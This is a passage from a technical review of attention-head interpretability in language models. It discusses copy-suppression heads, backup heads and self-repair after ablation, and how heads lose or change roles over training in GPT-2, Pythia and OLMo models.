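| 1B | L11H0 | 1.4%, 52.7% | −0.03, −7.27 | 41% |

For the last column, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap between the early and final leads, and all three models then preferred the right name. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed at most 11 per cent. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 barely helped, so the head had yet to learn the job and wasn't just doing it too weakly.

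These heads suppress the wrong name and so help with the task, whereas negative name movers suppress the right one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists both kinds in Pythia-160M: L8H9 suppresses the wrong name, and L9H5 suppresses the right one. Dahiya and Blondin's results therefore show when a helpful suppressor develops, but they don't trace the development of a head that opposes the right answer.

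Their choice of heads also exaggerates the contrast. They picked the copying heads for their harm at the early checkpoint and the suppressing heads for their benefit at the end, so we would expect each group to look strongest at the checkpoint used to pick it. But the early preference for the wrong name doesn't depend on this choice, and it shows that whatever suppression existed then was too weak to prevent it. The same order appeared in two separately trained GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, replacing the future suppressing head had almost no effect in either model. By the end of training, replacing it cut the right name's lead by 1.9 in one and 1.5 in the other.

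This order fits the hypothesis that suppression corrects naive copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin point out that suppression may become useful only once the model copies, or that something in the training data may cause copying to develop first. A head that reduced overconfidence would probably also develop later, since a model can't be overconfident until it makes confident predictions.

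### In what sense L10H7 is functional

GPT-2 Small has a lower loss on ordinary text with L10H7 than without it. The head also has a function in Cummins's sense, because its suppression of predicted copies helps to explain how the model avoids repeating itself. The same suppression makes the model worse at the names task. That harm is best seen as a spandrel, because it is a side effect of behaviour that helps elsewhere and nothing suggests that training favoured it for its own sake.

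It is less certain whether training kept the head because it lowers the loss. The head does lower the loss, and similar heads appear in separately trained models. But, as with the sorting model, a network that never formed such a head might have reached the same loss, here by learning to copy more selectively.

There is less evidence that these heads are backups or vestigial. Suppression weakens when the heads it opposes fail, which makes up for part of the damage, but the mechanism would do this even if training had not favoured a backup. There is also no sign that the heads once had a more useful role. In Pythia-160M, L8H9's push against the repeated name grew from −1.3 at step 3,000 to −4.6 at step 5,000 and −6.2 at the end of training, whereas a vestigial head's effect should fade.

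To find out why these heads form, researchers would have to intervene during training. They could limit copying, or train on text in which repeating a word is rarely a mistake, and see whether copy-suppression heads still appear. No published study seems to have done either in a language model, or to have tested how varying weight decay affects these heads.

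## Backup heads and self-repair

When a head that promotes a word is removed, a copy-suppression head has less to suppress, which by itself offsets part of the loss. Some heads appear to go further and perform the removed head's function. Wang and colleagues found these backup heads while checking whether their explanation of the names task in GPT-2 Small was complete.

### The names circuit

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can find the name that occurs twice, rule it out and output the other one. Wang and colleagues traced roughly this procedure through the model's heads:

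1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the word just after it. They record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
2. At the final "to", four heads read this record and write it into the residual stream, where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend less to "John".
3. Three name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it.

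The second step largely determines the answer. When the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with those from sentences where the names had swapped roles, the right name went from leading by an average of 3.55 logits to trailing by 3.16.

Most of these jobs had more than one head doing them, so Wang and colleagues might have missed some name movers. To check, they removed all three known ones at once by mean ablation. The right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent. Other late heads now promoted "Mary" more strongly, and the two negative name movers opposed it less, with one of them, L10H7, even promoting it slightly. Of the heads with no other role in the circuit, they called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

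Before the ablation, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, one mostly copied "John", and one attended to the second "John". The cut-off for the list was arbitrary, as the researchers say. Their circuit of 26 heads is also incomplete. When they removed certain sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits.

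Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and tested whether the backups preserve the lead. Removing the name movers cut the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs, and the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups do account for some of the repair. Since the backups had added 1.11 logits, holding them at their normal outputs might have lowered the lead by about twice as much as it did. Other components presumably made up the difference.

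The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues ranked all the remaining heads by how much more they mattered after the name movers were removed. The ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose loss did similar damage, the score averaged 0.40.

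### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a much larger model and a different task. They ran 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", through a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed one attention layer at a time by resampling and measured how this changed each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer.

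In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 promote the answer much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLP layers also responded. They normally lower the score of the top answer, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where both responses were strongest, they together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

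After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers did most of the compensating, but by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs. Only the growth in attention looks like a backup, because an MLP layer that subtracts less is not taking over the function of the ablated layer. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so they couldn't tell which heads were responsible.

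### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads while models read ordinary text, including GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia models of three sizes, and Llama 7B. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in that head's own direct effect. If nothing else in the model responds, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero.

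If the ablated head was raising the correct token's logit, a positive self-repair value means that the rest of the model compensated for the loss. If the head was lowering that logit, as a suppressor might, compensation gives a negative value. When self-repair is negative after the ablation of a head that raised the logit, later components have lowered the logit further. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and don't count it as repair.

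The experiments tested each head on the 2 per cent of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated on average for the head's removal, though rarely in full. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it was larger than the effect of the missing head, so removing a head that had been helping raised the correct token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, the direct effect on a token was almost useless for predicting the result of removing the head.

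Some of the repair comes from normalisation, which isn't a component that could take over a head's work at all. If only the final normalisation follows a head, and $S$ and $S'$ are its scales before and after the ablation, the correct logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the scale so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, resampling shrank the scale on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most.

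The share of all self-repair that normalisation explains is unclear. The paper's summary gives a figure of possibly 30 per cent, but this was calculated by dividing the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect and capping the result for each token between 0 and 100 per cent. The figure therefore measures how much of the head's lost effect normalisation restored, rather than its share of the total repair. If a model restored 60 per cent of a head's effect and normalisation supplied 30 percentage points of that, normalisation would account for half the repair.

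Individual neurons in the last MLP layer also contribute to self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed a late head from Llama 7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the head's effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Many such neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation. Which neurons help most varies with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens studied. Picking the most helpful of thousands of neurons after seeing the results exaggerates their importance, because many others changed slightly in both directions and their effects largely cancelled out.

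### Repair without a backup

A model can repair itself even if it contains nothing that resembles a backup. In this invented example, a copying head adds 3 to the right word's logit, and a later suppressor detects the prediction and takes away half of it:

| | Copier | Suppressor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | +3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Copier ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier ablated, suppressor held at its normal output | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

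Ablating the copier removes the 3 it adds to the logit, but it also stops the suppressor from subtracting 1.5, because there is no longer a prediction to suppress. The logit therefore falls by only 1.5, and self-repair is −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5. Half the damage is repaired, even though the suppressor only ever lowers the logit.

Opposition of this kind is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers write in seven families of open models. In five of them, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, especially in the first two thirds of the network. Interventions showed that the later layer adjusts the strength of its correction to what the earlier one wrote. In the OLMo models, the pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through training and then grew steadily despite weight decay,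 which is some evidence that the corrections are useful. Ablating one of these layers would also remove the next layer's usual correction, and an experimenter would record the result as self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. Instead of removing two of GPT-2 Small's name movers, they changed the heads' outputs by degrees. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the outputs are normal. At −1 they come from the same sentence with the names exchanged, and 0 is halfway between. The researchers then measured how much each later head contributed to the right name's lead and fitted a straight line:

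$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that a head contributes more to the correct name as the name movers contribute less. Of the ten later-layer heads tested, seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest at −0.89. The slopes of the five heads that the paper labels as backups add up to only −0.31. On this account, an ablation moves the model along a line that was already there, without switching anything on.

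The straight lines are evidence against a backup that stays off until the main head fails completely, but they don't rule out one that responds by degrees. The release of opposition can't fully explain the backup name movers' response, since Gong and colleagues found that these heads together already promoted the right name before the ablation. Two heads that Wang and colleagues thought most like name movers, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no clear response in this experiment, but Ahmad and colleagues had left the third name mover free to respond, and it did. The fits are also somewhat fragile. Without the measurement from the normal run, two of the later heads no longer qualified, while one head qualified even though it comes before the name movers and so can't respond to them.

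The same researchers tested smaller units, mostly single neurons, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 units that could respond, 52 opposed the signal the researchers altered and 16 passed it on. The researchers had picked units that write words about truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold more widely. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest.

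### Small and large models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured suppression and backup separately. They removed heads that copy the right name from six Pythia models, aiming each time to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and divided the repair according to where it came from:

| Model size | Logits removed | Weaker suppression | Other heads | MLPs and normalisation | Share restored |
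|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 32% |

In the smallest model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression, as in the invented example. In the 1B model, none of it did, and a single head accounted for at least 90 per cent of the positive response among the other heads. So weaker suppression does not explain all self-repair, at least if suppression means what copy-suppression heads do. GPT-2 XL falls in between. After Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads, 0.32 of the 0.97 logits of repair came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other heads and MLPs.

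The three smaller models recovered more than they had lost, while the largest recovered about a third. One reason may be that in smaller models, the lead for the right name overshoots its final value partway through the network, and later components trim it. An ablation removes some of the excess, so those components trim less. The lead in the two largest models never overshoots in this way, so an ablation has less trimming to reduce. This is a correlation across six models, each trained once, and the size of the overshoot depends on how one reads the intermediate layers.

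A small net repair can also be the sum of larger, opposing changes. In the 12B model, other heads restored a net 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 most responsive of them at their normal outputs, the damage grew by 0.30. In the 1B model, holding the main backup head at its normal output increased the damage by only 0.10, but holding both it and the suppressors increased the damage by 1.04. When only the backup head was held, the suppressors had compensated by suppressing less, so that test alone would have made the backup head seem unimportant.

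Repair also occurs when heads are degraded but not switched off. In the 410M model, the researchers reduced the weights of ten copying heads to four bits each. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

### Would training favour a backup?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had taught GPT-2 to cope when components fail. Suppose dropout deletes each attention weight with a probability of 10 per cent. A name mover that attends only to "Mary" then fails on one sentence in ten, and a second head that copies "Mary" lowers the loss on those sentences. But if three name movers fail independently, they all fail together on only one sentence in a thousand, so there is little reason to train eight more heads.

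Research on dropout gives this idea limited support. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that small MLP-only networks represented up to 50% fewer distinct features when trained with dropout. It proposes that each feature spreads over more neurons to survive the deletions, leaving room for fewer features. All the copies are active in normal operation, so this redundancy doesn't involve one part taking over from another. Dropout could even reduce some kinds of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues found correction between neighbouring layers in every model family they tested except GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. They tentatively blame dropout for the exceptions, though those two families differ from the rest in other ways too.

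The model in the Hydra experiment and the Pythia models showed self-repair even though they were trained without dropout. Many current language models are probably also trained without it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models pretrained without dropout did best on every measure, and notes that reports on recent open models such as Llama don't mention using it. No published study seems to have compared self-repair in two language models that differ only in dropout.

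McGrath and colleagues point out that without dropout, training never removes a head, so a backup looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest that gradient descent might occasionally break a component by accident, a kind of natural dropout, so that a model with backups would do better over the whole of training. They stress that this is a conjecture. Even if a backup formed while a component was broken, weight decay would start to shrink the backup once that component recovered.

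A more promising idea is that heads regularly fail to do their work on ordinary text, without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda describe the network as refining its prediction in steps, with each head doing its task only if the residual stream shows that the task is still undone. On general text, the backup name movers do sometimes move names. They also began to do so on the names task when they received the residual stream that the main name movers read. Removing the main name movers would then put the backups in a situation they had often encountered in training.

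This would explain why the backups exist without supposing that training prepared them for ablations. It also fits a remark by Wang and colleagues that training is unlikely to favour perfect duplicates, but heads with different uses can look redundant on one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda treat the idea as speculative. Giving a late head an earlier version of the residual stream removes the output of every layer in between, so the head receives an input that would never normally occur. Some heads, including induction heads, don't seem to be repaired at all.

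### What a malfunctioning backup would have to be

Even if training favoured a head for taking over from the main head, its poor repair is a malfunction only if it did better in training when the main head's output was missing. Otherwise, it may be doing what it has always done.

Partial repair doesn't meet this standard. The suppressor in the invented example recovers half the loss while working perfectly, and any component that responds in proportion to a prediction will recover some fraction of the loss. The 70 per cent recovery in the Hydra experiment would be a failure only if the model had been trained to recover 100 per cent.

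Excessive repair is a better candidate for a mistake, especially in Pythia-1B, where it came mainly from one head and added more than the ablated heads had supplied. But this made the model favor the right name by a larger margin, which is hardly a mistake on this task. It might be a mistake on ordinary text if it made the model too confident, and measuring the loss on such text would show whether it does. On single tokens, some of the excess may come from the misleading information that resampling inserts.

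If removing a helpful head makes later components do worse, they probably needed its output as an input, which is a simpler explanation for repair with the wrong sign than a faulty backup. One of GPT-2 Small's backups, L11H2, mostly copied the wrong name before the ablation, which could suggest that it had learned the task badly. But in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, its contribution to the right name grew more steeply than any other backup's when the name movers' signal weakened, so its normal behaviour was a poor guide to how it would respond.

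L10H7 is an even less likely case, although it compensates more than any other head in that experiment. Gupta and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that copy-suppression heads attend about equally to both names without the name movers' signal, so they lower both and have little effect on one name's lead over the other.

A clear case of a malfunctioning backup head would need a model whose training makes replacing other heads part of a head's function, for instance by switching off whole heads at random. A head in that model would be malfunctioning if it replaced another head well at an early checkpoint but badly at a later one, while the model still needed the replacement. No published study seems to have found such a head.

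## Heads left over from earlier training

Researchers who have followed attention heads through training have found many that lose a role, but they have not yet shown that any of these heads stayed in the model without doing anything useful.

### What would count as proof

To show that a head is vestigial, a researcher needs evidence that it lowered the loss at an earlier checkpoint, that another component then took over its function, and that the head is still there but no longer helps.

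Removing A from the final model isn't enough to establish the last point. If A and B both still do the work, removing A alone costs nothing either. The difference appears when the researcher removes B, as in these invented increases in loss:

| Heads removed | Early checkpoint | Final model if A is vestigial | Final model if A and B are redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
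| A and B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The ablations also have to cover a wide range of text, since A may have acquired a new function on other kinds of text. If ablating A does raise the loss, continuing to train the model without A would show whether other components had merely come to depend on it.

The earlier benefit needs measuring too, because an effect can reverse during training. On the names task, *Detection Without Suppression* replaced what the model had computed at the repeated name with the equivalent from a sentence without a repeat. Early in training, when the model mostly chose the wrong name, this improved the right name's lead by 0.94 logits. After the model had learned the task, the same replacement reduced the lead by 4.13 logits.

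### Heads that drop out of a stable algorithm

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they scored how closely the behavior of heads matched known types, such as name movers or successor heads. A successor head reads an item such as "Thursday" and promotes the next one, "Friday".

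In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, 10 per cent of the way through training. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its role towards the end of training, just as L11H0 began to behave more like a successor head.

The model's method for the names task hardly changed in the meantime. For each step, the researchers ablated the heads thought to carry it out and divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have contributed. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of the final step, and the shares for the earlier steps were generally above 50 per cent. These shares did not change dramatically when individual heads stopped taking part. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a circuit that is still forming, where the highest-ranked heads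 change but the relation they compute stays the same.

Tigges and colleagues don't establish what happens to the heads that drop out. L4H6 stopped moving names, but it may still have lowered the loss in some other way. It is also unclear whether L11H0 displaced L5H9 or filled a gap L5H9 had left. The researchers suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady, and leave the mechanism to future work. Pythia's checkpoints are public, so anyone could test whether L4H6 stayed useful by ablating it on ordinary text before and after the change, but no published study seems to have done this.

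### Turnover in factual recall

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed all 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B, an open language model, on 160 facts such as the capital of Canada. They used 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the finished model. At each one they traced the prediction back through the network and kept only the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold.

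They then sorted the heads by how widely they contributed. General heads contributed throughout the sentences, while answer-specific heads contributed only to the answers for particular facts. A head that passed none of the thresholds counted as deactivated. From one checkpoint to the next, general heads kept their role 95 per cent of the time and answer-specific heads only 48 per cent. Of the answer-specific heads, 21 per cent began to contribute to a whole type of fact, and 29 per cent became deactivated.

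Most of these heads may not be leftovers. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, the researchers counted 402 switches from answer-specific to deactivated and 427 in the opposite direction, so many heads were probably close to the threshold. The number of active heads also rose during training, from 113 to 423, which means more heads gained a role in factual recall than lost one. The roughly 60 per cent that remained deactivated may have been used for text unrelated to these facts.

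Hakimi and colleagues also report that only 20 per cent of the answer-specific heads found in either the last intermediate checkpoint or the finished model were found in both. The researchers describe this checkpoint as the one just before the final model, but more than two thirds of the 2.7 trillion training tokens came after it, so the turnover was less rapid than that description suggests.

### Ghost heads

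A head can also appear to gain and lose a function because of how researchers measure it. *Ghost Heads Across Training*, a 2026 study of OLMo-3-7B, uses activation patching, which inserts a component's output from one run of the model into another to see whether the right answer returns. The study compares a greedy measure, based on the single answer the model ranks highest, with a distributional one, based on all the probabilities. The two measures agree on most components, but ghost heads restore the greedy answer well and have almost no effect on the distribution.

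A near tie could produce this disagreement. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30 in the damaged run and a wrong one has 0.31, and inserting a head's output swaps the two. The top answer is now correct, so the head scores perfectly on the greedy measure, even though each probability has moved by only 0.01 and the loss has fallen by only 0.03.

Ghost heads were most prominent when the training objective changed, and they declined within each phase. During mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. Reinforcement learning also changes the objective but did not bring the ghost heads back, so a new objective isn't always enough to produce them. The pattern appeared in three model families.

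The name suggests that the head once had a function and lost it, and a head left over from the previous objective might well behave this way. But near ties may also be more common when a model has just started on a new objective, in which case the heads may never have done anything important. A researcher who used only the greedy measure would see a function appear and then disappear, and could mistake the head for a vestigial one.

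### The complexity of a single head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the local learning coefficient (LLC) to one head at a time. Let $V_h(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings of the head's own weights that raise the loss by less than $\epsilon$ while all the other weights stay fixed. The refined LLC is

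$$\lambda_h = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\, \log_2 \frac{V_h(\epsilon/2)}{V_h(\epsilon)}$$

A higher value means the head's weights must be specified more precisely. The researchers can also calculate the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much of the head's complexity concerns that text.

Researchers tracked the complexity of each attention head while training a two-layer language model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The heads' complexity curves started out alike and then diverged, and grouping the curves by shape gave the same types of head as classifying the heads by behaviour. Induction heads ended up simpler than heads that had memorised many common phrases, since a single copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases. Low complexity therefore doesn't mean that a head is useless. Two induction heads had almost the same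 complexity on general text, but one was much more complex on code. Ablations confirmed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns of punctuation and symbols.

To look for heads that had given up simple work, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured the loss against the predictions of a one-layer model, which can learn only fairly simple phrases. By this measure, the complexity of the phrase heads in the first layer began to fall about when the model started to develop the heads it needs for induction. The researchers then ablated heads at step 8,500 and at the end of training, step 50,000, and looked at which predictions suffered most. (They number both layers and heads from zero.)

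| Head | Role at step 8,500 | Role at step 50,000 | What became of the old role |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H7 | Completing words such as "transactions", and "than" after "more" | Helping to match brackets and quotation marks | L1H1 took over "than" |
| L0H0 | Predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" | Other common phrases, and "ago" inside words such as "Santiago" | L1H0 took over "years ago" |
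| L0H1 and L0H4 | Predicting simple phrases | Attending to the previous token, which induction requires | Not traced |

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues saw no sign that L1H0 was involved with "ago" at the earlier checkpoint. L0H0 therefore has two of the three features of a vestigial head, an early function and an identifiable successor, but it isn't vestigial because it still does other work. It may not even have lost its earlier roles completely, since a head can still help slightly with predictions that are no longer among those it affects most.

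Another head in the same model, L0H5, is a better candidate. It attends almost entirely to the current token. The damage from ablating it peaked while the induction heads were forming and then fell. How much the second layer's phrase heads read from it rose and fell at about the same time. The researchers say they don't fully understand what it does. But it still seems to help predict some phrases at the end of training, and nobody has identified a component that took over its earlier role.

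A vestigial head wouldn't necessarily have a low refined LLC. If its output matrix is still large, a small change in its weights could make its output to the residual stream harmful, so the loss would still be sensitive to those weights.

### Induction heads that change roles

Some heads in larger models change from a well-understood role to another. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studies how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as ten words each paired with its opposite. Induction heads could help by finding and copying earlier patterns. Function-vector heads instead write a vector that compactly represents the task. Adding this vector to a prompt with scrambled examples is usually enough to make the model perform the task.

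In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had first been about as good at induction as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may help a head learn something better, after which the head stops doing induction. Or the head may do both, and its induction score may fall only because its attention now serves other purposes too. They favour the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces performance. This shows that a head can be important without doing induction, but not that the heads which changed have stopped doing it. Ablating those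 heads on repeated text at successive checkpoints would test this more directly.

The induction heads that never changed were still helping the models make use of long texts, though they look like leftovers if we test them only on these tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did about as little damage to task performance as removing random heads. But removing them reduced how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

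In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced what happened to the heads behind an ability that disappeared. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters followed by a third for the model to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third. At first the model found the matching character and copied its label. Later it memorised each character's label and used the context only to check which labels were available. By the end of training it could no longer learn a new pairing from the context.

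The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second-layer induction heads kept copying labels, but as part of the new strategy. The researchers confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as they had before, except those from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing. The model lost its old ability but still used both layers of heads.

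The earlier strategy may have left a trace. The later strategy doesn't require two layers, since a one-layer model can learn it. Yet when Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the values that the second layer uses, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 59.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The second layer may depend on the first only because the two had already learned to work together. If so, a dependence between heads has survived from the earlier stage, and all of them would appear useful under ablation. The researchers suspect, however, that the first layer now converts labels into a form that the second can match with characters, which would be a real contribution.

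### Repurposed, faded or idle

A head that loses its role can meet one of three fates:

| Fate | What an experiment would find | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repurposed | Ablation no longer affects the old task but does harm elsewhere | Yes, in small transformers, and probably in Pythia |
| Faded | The head's output shrinks to almost nothing | In the sorting model, but not clearly in a language model |
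| Idle but intact | The weights remain, and ablation costs nothing on any text | Not in any head with a known earlier function |

An idle but intact head would be fully vestigial, and a fading head is vestigial until it is gone. Large models contain many heads that are idle on a given input, but the histories of these heads are mostly unknown. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts the heads that attend to the first token at successive checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. These counts can show when such heads become common, but not whether they did something else before. Many heads in the small translation model became dispensable during training, which also suggests that some may be vestigial, but they may have become redundant without becoming idle.

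Repurposing may also be the best-documented fate partly because it is the easiest to find. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, traced the heads with the strongest induction or function-vector scores, so they could easily have missed a head that lost one role without gaining the other. To learn how common each fate is, researchers would have to select heads when they lose a role and then follow all of them.

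### Following displaced heads under different decay

Weight decay should affect what happens to a leftover head. Two studies of in-context learning come close to testing this. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning still faded when weight decay applied only to the attention layers, but lasted better when it applied only to the MLPs. The researchers suggest that answers memorised in the MLPs were displacing in-context learning, and that decay limited this memorisation. In the simplified model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), the attention weight behind in-context learning keeps growing unless its size is penalised, in which case it can shrink once the network has memorised its data well enough.

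Decay can therefore affect whether a mechanism loses its role, although the ability also faded in transformers trained without decay. Neither result shows what happens to individual heads afterwards. No published study seems to have tracked displaced heads under different strengths of decay.

The cleanest way to do this would be to take a checkpoint at which a head has just lost its role and continue training several copies of the model, each with a different decay from then on. With AdamW and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a head with no effect on the loss should retain these shares of its output after 20,000 more steps:

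| Weight decay | Output remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 3% |

A repurposed head should depart from this decay schedule and settle at a size that its new function can sustain. Random gradients can also keep a useless head's weights from shrinking, so the researchers would need to check whether the weights keep their direction, and also ablate the head on varied text in every copy of the model. If displaced heads remain without a function when there is no decay but vanish at ordinary decay strengths, then decay removes them, and vestigial heads should be most common in models trained briefly or with little decay. If most displaced heads take on new functions at every decay strength, vestigial heads should be rare regardless of decay.
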